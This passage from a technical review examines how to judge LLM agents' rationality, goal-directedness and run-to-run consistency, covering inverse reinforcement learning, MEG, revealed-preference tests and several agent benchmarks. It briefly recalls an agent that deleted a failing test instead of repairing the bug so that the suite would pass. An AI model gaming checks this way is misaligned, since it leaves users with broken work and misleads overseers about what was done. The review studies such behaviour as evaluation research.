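But explicit lookahead may not be the only remedy. In household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time without searching through simulated futures. Training may have built some foresight into that agent's choices.

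### What training on whole runs improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after training that rewarded the result of a whole run. They used FrozenLake, the grid with holes that also appears in *TIDE*, because its small size let them compute the exact $Q^*$ of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, a coding task, they scored each step by the share of tests the code passed. To compare individual choices, they sampled 16 actions from each version of the model in the same states.

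| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in eight runs, before and after training | 61.6% → 72.4% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| The same, with a quarter of the step limit | 30.3% → 28.7% | 34.0% → 29.2% |
| States in which the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when continuing after an error, before and after training | 38.6% → 51.3% | 22.9% → 38.5% |

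The trained model solved more tasks, although it chose better in fewer than half of the ordinary states. Its main advantage was in recovering from errors, which takes extra steps. That probably explains why the advantage disappeared under a tight step limit. Qwen3-8B also lost its advantage under a tight limit on both tasks, but the step-by-step figures above come only from the 4B model.

These results support the claim that good runs require more than good individual steps, but not quite in the way Wang and colleagues mean it. On FrozenLake, $Q^*$ already accounts for all future rewards, and even by that standard the trained model's choices in ordinary states were no better on average. The model was therefore not giving up immediate gains for later ones.

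The block example helps explain how runs can improve without better choices in the average state. In that example, the losses at each step add up to the regret of the whole run, as they do with exact $Q^*$ values, apart from discounting. A run's regret therefore depends on how much the agent loses in the states it reaches. Zhu and colleagues drew their ordinary states equally from both models' runs, so their average doesn't reflect how often the trained model reaches each state. An auditor who tests agents in a fixed set of situations could miss an improvement for the same reason.

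### Bad choices and bad information

A costly action can come from a bad choice or from bad information. Regret doesn't distinguish them, because the best plan assumes complete knowledge.

Suppose a player chooses between A, which scores 4 points if the opponent also chooses A, and B, which scores 3 points if the opponent also chooses B. A mismatch scores nothing. The player believes the opponent chooses A 70% of the time, but the true figure is 30%.

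| Choice | Expected payoff given the player's belief | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The player expects a higher reward from A than from B, so choosing A is rational and choosing B would be irrational, even though A has a regret of 0.9 and B has none.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for this kind of mismatch in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models repeatedly played two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. To estimate what a model believed about that strategy, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the strategy from the numbers inside the network just before it answers. They also asked the models directly what they believed.

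The best reply to the model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Acting on its decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement, so bad information explains very little of its loss.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for what the probe finds, since a model can contain information it never uses. A similar formula applied directly to the game's history predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. But the models' stated beliefs would have supported better play too, which makes the mismatch harder to dismiss. The models could answer with only a single letter, so the result may not apply to agents that can work out the payoffs before acting.

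Auditors usually can't look inside a model, but they can see what information it received before it acted. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 656 workplace cases for *From Evidence to Action*, most of which specify the facts an agent must establish before acting. For instance, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent must confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Information about another charge doesn't count, even if the amounts are the same.

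The tests covered five models, each in two harnesses: GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In tasks that required a single action, agents acted before they had all the evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted. When they did have all the evidence, they acted correctly 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, and 83.3% of the time in the other. The agents' main weakness in these tasks was incomplete investigation. The gap between how well they investigated and how well they acted may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because agents may complete their investigations more often in easier cases.

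Sobotka and colleagues found that agents had good information but chose poorly, whereas Lin and colleagues found that agents usually chose well once their information was complete. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent that knows the facts can decide a refund by applying a written rule, but it has to calculate the best move in a game. The studies also tested different models, so each result may not hold for the models in the other study.

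Lin and colleagues then removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash again. The agents acted less often, but still did so in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, though not necessarily before acting. An auditor who checks only for a lookup would pass many of these runs, so the auditor also has to check when the lookup happened and what it returned.

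## Can rationality be judged when the goal is unknown?

If the goal is unknown, an auditor can't tell from a log of actions alone whether an agent behaved rationally, because any sequence of actions is optimal for some goal. In the first section, one agent deleted a failing test instead of repairing the username fault. That was irrational given the bug report, but it was an efficient way to make the test suite pass. To judge such a run without the bug report, an auditor has to make assumptions, and the methods below differ mainly in their assumptions.

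### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented as a reward function, which assigns points to states or actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, is optimal. This set always includes a constant reward. If every state is worth five points, every route earns the same total, so an agent that wanders at random does as well as any other.

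Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a policy $\pi$ to be optimal. For every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy and when it takes action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state, by the same algebra that gave the expected number of visits in an absorbing chain. The condition therefore requires that no single action lead to better states than the policy's choice. If $R$ is constant, all states are equally good, so the left side is zero and every policy passes.

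Excluding constant rewards doesn't solve the problem. A reward function can give one point for each action the agent takes and nothing for any other, which makes the agent's behaviour the only optimal behaviour. For example, an agent that runs the same failing test three times is behaving optimally if the reward is for running it three times.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices everywhere because they differ only in scale and an added constant. A more serious problem is that behavior in one environment may fit two different goals. If a maze has cheese and water in the same corner, an observer can't tell which one a mouse is after without moving one of them to another corner. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set the transition rules freely needs only a small number of environments to recover any non-constant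 reward, up to scale and an added constant.

### Goals and mistakes

That proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including any biases and errors. For a mouse that always walks towards the cheese, at least four combinations fit:

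| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It picks the best action |
| To avoid cheese | It picks the worst action |
| Nothing | It walks towards cheese regardless of what it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks the action with the most points now |

All four predict the same moves in every maze, so further observation can't separate them.

A preference for the simplest explanation can't distinguish an agent that is good at pursuing a goal from one that is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. By this measure, the second row of the table is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. The third and fourth rows are never much more complex than the simplest explanation available. Any explanation that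 fits produces the policy when its planner is run on its reward, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into either row.

These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which a favourite explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a *person* is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This second claim is a conjecture and may not hold for a simple program in a maze, but the problem of the minus signs applies to any agent.

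### Assumptions that restore an answer

One solution is to assume a particular kind of mistake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent takes better actions more often, according to

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the value of the state, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. This model rules out the mouse that always picks the worst action. It also lets us infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent picks each. If an agent goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, the value of going left is higher by $\lambda \ln 4$.

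Observing an agent in one environment still isn't enough to determine its rewards. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but the agent's policy gives only 30 independent probabilities, because the four in each state must add up to 1. The ten missing numbers reflect an ambiguity between present and future rewards. For example, a coding agent that tests after every edit may value testing itself or the working repair that testing leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The observer must already know $\lambda$ and how the environment works.

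An auditor can vary a software agent's environment far more easily than a person's. The assumption about noise is harder to defend, because the loops described earlier are systematic errors, not random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify what counts as a mistake and cannot be inferred from any amount of observation.

Most agents have written instructions, though, which provide a candidate goal. The auditor can then test how well that goal predicts the agent's actions, which is easier than finding the agent's true goal.

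### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this question into a number. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that scores the possible results.
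2. For each level of success an agent could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices.
4. Subtract how well a uniformly random guess predicts them.

For a single decision with $K$ possible actions, the result in bits is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right] - \log_2 \frac{1}{K}.$$

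The policy $\pi_\beta$ chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows its probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, left or right with equal probability. The candidate goal gives +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives a probability of $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$ for moving towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is

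$$0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx -0.72.$$

A random guess scores −1, so MEG is about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.)

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

The table is symmetrical because $\beta$ can be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, so MEG, like the simplicity measure, can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that agents don't aim to fail.

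In longer tasks, MEG adds up the evidence from every decision. Ten choices among four actions can yield up to 20 bits, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

An auditor with a set of logged runs can average over them instead of using exact probabilities. With few runs, however, choosing $\beta$ to fit the data inflates the score. A mouse that moves at random would score about 0.08 bits on average over ten observed moves, although its true score is zero. Logs alone are also not enough for tasks with many steps, because the auditor has to run other policies in the environment to find out what the candidate goal predicts.

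### Searching over goals

If the auditor has no candidate goal, MEG can search for one. The auditor chooses the variables that the goal might concern, and the method takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. For the mouse, if the variable is whether it gets the cheese, only three functions matter: wanting cheese, avoiding it and being indifferent. In larger tasks, a neural network represents the utility function, and an algorithm adjusts it step by step to improve the prediction. This search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

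An agent's score depends heavily on which variables the auditor considers. If the goal could concern the agent's own actions, every agent that always acts the same way in the same state would get the maximum score, for the reason given earlier. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't reveal much. Leaving out an important variable can instead make an agent seem less goal-directed than it is. The agent that deleted a test might look strongly directed towards "all tests pass", but an auditor who measured only whether the validator refuses a line break would see little sign of a goal.

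MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the agent must reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they replaced more of an optimal policy's moves with random ones, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal area from one square along each edge to four and tested an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its moves better than the real one did.

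A search for the most predictive goal can therefore return a more specific goal than the one the agent was built to pursue. To distinguish the two goals, the auditor would have to block the nearest squares and see whether the agent goes to the others.

### Separating effort from ability

A low MEG score may also mean that an agent tried and failed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use an agent makes of the abilities it has:

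$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Each term is an average over many attempts. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15.0 cm, the agent's towers average 16.2 cm, and its measured abilities would allow 17.4 cm. Its score is $1.2/2.4 = 0.5$. A clumsier agent whose abilities would allow only 16.2 cm would score 1 with the same towers. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities.

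To estimate the full-use result, Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately. In the tower task, the agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A separate test asks the agent only to estimate one block's height, and records its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights, picks the two blocks that appear tallest and calculates the height of the resulting tower. There are four main tasks:

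| Task | What the agent does | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measures blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divides blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Does the same, but also builds the towers | The same, plus building |
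| Combined | Does all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In the building tasks, the environment replaces 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. On the cognitive effort task, however, several models used their full abilities.

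The clearest evidence is that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower. Longer contexts didn't explain the drop. General ability didn't explain it either, since GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

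The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that a model tries its best in the separate tests. If it is careless there too, the researchers underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues found that models nearly always did, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

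The identification problem also arises here. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short, so an agent that stops measuring early could be efficiently pursuing a second goal. Everitt and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to the goal in the prompt. Their results may also be out of date, because they excluded models trained for long reasoning. Those models often invented the environment's replies and were difficult to test systematically.

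### Judging actions by what the agent represents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model to see whether its poor choices came from bad information. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes.

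The agent made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its moves were always optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't simply favouring one direction.

Arghal and colleagues then looked for a goal that nobody had given the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key, compared with about half for random moves. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the agent might favour that route even without the key. Arghal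 and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games that keys are worth having. Changing one object at a time is a modest version of the experiments that Amin and Singh's proof requires.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict the content of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe got around 70% of squares right. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. The researchers call the probe's predictions a cognitive map, and calculated which moves would be optimal if the map were accurate.

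On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), which would be odd if the map guided them. Some wrong moves would also be correct on an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal in an open grid. The decoded map accounted for 88.4% of wrong moves in fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes, where chance matches are less likely. The maps accounted for more moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but loosening the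 standard this way would raise the figure for any map.

It also matters that the map comes from activations before the model starts reasoning, because the model can reread the grid while it reasons. After reasoning, the decoded maps were less accurate (60% of squares, down from 75%), but another probe predicted the next move better (66.5%, up from 41.5%). The activations also contained traces of a longer plan. Before reasoning, the second probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

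None of this proves that the model uses the map. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions that the probes read, had no effect. An auditor can use such a probe to find runs in which a mistaken picture of the world may explain a bad move, but can't excuse the move on that basis.

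### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with a mouse that wants cheese but is in a maze without any. It can do no better than wander, so wandering and seeking look the same. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it walks, every move is again optimal. MEG gives zero in both cases as long as the analyst's model records that the mouse can't affect the result. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every possible behaviour then scores zero. That seems acceptable if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a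 mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also think Everitt and colleagues' formula could handle a stone by allowing for its lack of abilities, but the formula would then divide zero by zero.

The objection about the *detail* of goals is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the food from another mouse. An experimenter can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese for bread, but some finer distinction will always remain untested. In the CliffWorld result, for example, a narrower goal beat the true one.

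They also point out that MEG treats everything around the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice react to each other, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This limitation may be manageable for a customer-service benchmark, because the same program can play the customer in every run and count as part of the environment. It would be a serious obstacle for agents that negotiate with each other.

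Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle what its goal is, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This result has little bearing on the grid-world probes, which read the activations of a single model and look for a map instead of a goal. Their point that a system's internal state need not contain the goal an observer would name applies more directly. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow.

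Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without attributing goals. But someone still has to decide what counts as persisting, and in what. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions explicit. An auditor can do this by reporting the candidate goal, the variables and the environment along with the score. Others can then check whether one agent's moves fit "reach the corner square" better than another's in the same grid, even if nobody can establish what either agent really wants.

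### Do the choices fit any stable preference?

Economists can test whether a set of purchases could all come from one stable preference without first proposing what the goal is. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this test on language models because it needs neither correct answers nor human ratings.

The test compares the bundle of goods an agent buys with the other bundles it could have afforded. The purchase reveals that the agent likes the chosen bundle at least as much as each of the others. If another bundle cost less, the agent must like the chosen one strictly more, assuming it always has some use for extra goods. The choices are inconsistent if these comparisons form a cycle that includes a strict one. By Afriat's theorem, choices fit some utility function in which more is better if and only if they contain no such cycle.

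Suppose an agent buys apples and pears on two occasions:

| Prices (apple, pear) | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 apples | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 pears | 4 | 2 |

The first time, the agent could have bought two pears for half the money, so it must prefer two apples. The second time, it could have bought two apples for half the money, so it must prefer two pears. No stable preference fits both choices. If the agent had bought four of the cheaper fruit each time, its choices wouldn't contradict each other, because it couldn't have afforded four of the other fruit on either occasion.

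The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. A comparison counts only if the rejected bundle cost no more than a share $e$ of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. Here each rejected bundle cost $2/4$ of the money spent. For any $e$ above 0.5 both comparisons count and contradict each other, and below 0.5 neither counts, so the index is 0.5. Fully consistent choices score 1. Andrews notes that inconsistent choices can also score 1 if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, which random prices make very unlikely.

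Every behaviour is optimal for some goal, and the test gets around this problem only by restricting which goals are allowed. It assumes that more is better, which excludes the constant reward. It also assumes that only quantities matter, which excludes a buyer who wants whatever is most expensive, even though that goal would explain both purchases in the table.

Language models can do very well on this test. Andrews cites *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people achieved in similar experiments. Each decision involved only two goods, and the number of budgets was limited, so tests with more goods and budgets might find more violations. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a specialist role,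 such as economist, made its choices considerably less consistent. An agent's instructions usually include a role, so results for a model without one may not apply to the agent.

A high score doesn't show that the preference is good, because an agent that consistently spends a customer's money on the wrong things would also score high.

Ordinary agent runs rarely contain the information the test needs. A log records the action the agent took but not all the actions its budget allowed, and tools seldom have prices. The budgets must also overlap enough that the agent sometimes turns down a bundle it buys elsewhere, because otherwise its choices can't contradict each other. The agent's situation also changes with every step. For example, a coding agent that reads a file and then runs a test has learned what the file contains, but its preferences haven't changed.

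An analyst could supply the missing budgets in an experiment. The harness would give the agent four credits for a task, charge two for a search and one for a test, then restore the starting point and swap the prices. An agent that bought two searches when searches were expensive and two tests when tests were expensive would repeat the violation in the table. The analyst would need several runs at each set of prices, because an agent whose choices vary randomly between identical runs could produce the same violation.

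## Does the agent act the same way when the task is repeated?

An agent that tests its repair in one run may test every repair or only half of them. A single run can't show which, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. At the usual 95% confidence level, one run with a test is compatible with any testing rate above 5%. If ten runs all include a test, the rate is at least 74% at the same confidence level.

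Agents can act inconsistently even with deliberate randomness turned off. At a "temperature" of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, using this setting for all but the reasoning models, which don't offer it. Agents still often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Rounding errors in the hardware can vary with how busy the server is, and a tiny error can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), runs diverge early, and small differences grow as runs get longer because each action depends on what came before it.

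A fairly stable success rate can hide a lot of this variation. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, reports that overall accuracy can have a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points between reruns while 59% of individual questions flip between right and wrong.

### Four ways to compare two runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines four scores for the similarity of two runs. All four use action types and range from 0 to 1.

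- **First action:** 1 if both runs start with the same type of action, otherwise 0.
- **Set of actions:** the number of types that occur in both runs, divided by the number that occur in either.
- **Frequencies:** 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of each action type in the two runs and $H$ is entropy in bits.
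- **Order:** 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer run. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

Suppose an agent reads, edits, then tests in one run, and reads, tests, then edits in another. Both runs start with a read, contain the same three action types and use each type once, so the first three scores are 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the order score is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. Only the order score reflects the difference, which matters because the agent never tested its edit in the second run.

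| Runs compared | First action | Set | Frequencies | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, edit, test / read, test, edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Read, edit, test / read, edit, test, edit, test | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The second row shows a weakness of the order score. Both runs could come from an agent that follows a fixed rule of testing every edit and editing again if the test fails. The order score still drops to 0.60 because the longer run needed another round of editing and testing.

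### What varies between runs

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models do 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so any variation came from the models. The average order score was 0.87, but agreement between the arguments of calls at the same position was only 0.69 on the same scale. The agents mostly followed the same procedure each time but varied the search terms, dates and message texts.

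Yagubyan also found that similar order is associated with success. Model-task combinations with an order score of at least 0.90 produced correct runs 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Agreement between arguments was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign.

Both results depend partly on the marking scheme. A run counts as correct only if it calls every required tool, so leaving one out lowers both the order score and the success rate. The scheme also checks only a few key arguments, so most differences in arguments can't count against a run. In a τ-bench refund, a wrong amount would matter a great deal.

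Yagubyan also reports that when runs differ, the first difference occurs in the first two calls 60% of the time, and suggests that monitors could check only those two calls. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so there were usually few later calls in which runs could first differ.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call "what but not when." They conclude that agents choose similar actions across repeated runs but vary the order, because their agents had much higher frequency scores than order scores. Some of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated. In the second row of the table above, the frequency score is 0.98 and the order score is 0.60, although the agent only repeated two steps.

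### Does variation predict failure?

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether differences between runs can identify failures. Five models did the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench and 200 tasks from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. For each task, the researchers recorded one run at temperature zero and three at 0.7. They used the similarity between the first run and the other three to predict whether the first run had succeeded.

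The table compares this with other kinds of evidence. The researchers took the best score from each kind of evidence for each combination of model and dataset, and the third column shows the average of those scores.

| Evidence | Extra cost per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of actions | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
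| Another model's judgment that two runs had the same result | Three runs and three calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Probabilities of the words in each action | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Similarity of final messages | Three runs | 0.603 | 0.832 |

An average of 0.705 is useful, but it overstates what an auditor could expect, because the auditor would have to choose one of the four action scores in advance and the best choice varied. The first action was almost uninformative on τ²-bench, where agents usually begin with a message to the customer. The set of actions did best most often, reaching 0.819 for gpt-oss-20b on the airline tasks. On BFCL, the same model's frequency and order scores were 0.31 and 0.29, so *similar* runs were more likely to fail. But the model succeeded on only 5% of the BFCL tasks, so these two figures are based on about ten successes.

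Asking the model to assess its own run did nearly as well as comparing actions, with much less compute. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested three models on another set of questions and found that agreement between runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' stated confidence was close to chance at 0.48 to 0.55. The better method seems to depend on the task and the model. The same paper found that a majority vote over several runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, so disagreement is more useful as a warning than as a way to find the right answer.

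On τ²-bench, the simulated customer's messages also change from run to run, so an agent may act differently only because the customer wrote something different. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only gpt-4o-mini's next action on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.588. Much of the predictive value may therefore come from differences that build up over a whole run.

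### Comparing choices made in the same state

Once two runs have diverged, the agent faces different situations, so the same policy may produce different actions. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares actions only where runs reach the same state. A state includes the agent's current surroundings and what it has already learned or done. For each state, the paper calculates the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action with the same arguments. On average, this share equals $1 - D(s)$, where $D(s)$ is the diversity of repeated choices defined earlier.

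In the paper's example, an agent has to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of ten runs begin by looking around, and five go straight to a countertop. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 20 agree on the first action, so the score for the starting state is $20/45$, or 0.44. All ten runs later reach a second countertop, take the same actions from there on, and succeed. A single similarity score for the whole task wouldn't show that the runs differ only during the search, where the difference does no harm.

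Ma and colleagues also combine the states into an overall score:

$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\text{number of actions in all runs}}$$

Here $S_v$ is the agreement in state $v$, and $n_v$ is the number of runs that visited it. $S_v$ is zero if only one run visited the state. The researchers tested three models on household, app and shopping tasks, with ten runs per task. They counted a task as a success if at least half its runs succeeded. The measure's average AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.729 for the best earlier measure of consistency and 0.769 for the models' stated confidence.

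This score also makes long or looping runs look inconsistent. Suppose ten identical runs each take 50 actions while circling through the same five states. The formula counts each state only once per run, so the score is $50/500 = 0.1$. In the household tasks, failed runs took 46 to 48 steps and successful ones 15 to 23, so length alone might predict much of what the score predicts. Ma and colleagues did not include length among the measures they compared.

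### Different actions or a different order?

Auditors may also want to know whether rewording the task changes how an agent acts. Comparing one run of each version isn't enough, because two runs of the *same* version also differ. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing groups of runs.

Their method uses a kernel, a similarity score that allows each run to be treated as a point in space. The distance between two groups of points is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

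$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k_{\text{original}} + \bar k_{\text{changed}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{between}}$$

The first two terms are the average similarities between runs of the same version, and the last uses the average similarity between runs of different versions. If all three averages are 0.7, the result is zero. The agent varies from run to run, but the new wording makes no detectable difference. If the average between versions is 0.5 and the other two are still 0.7, the result is 0.4.

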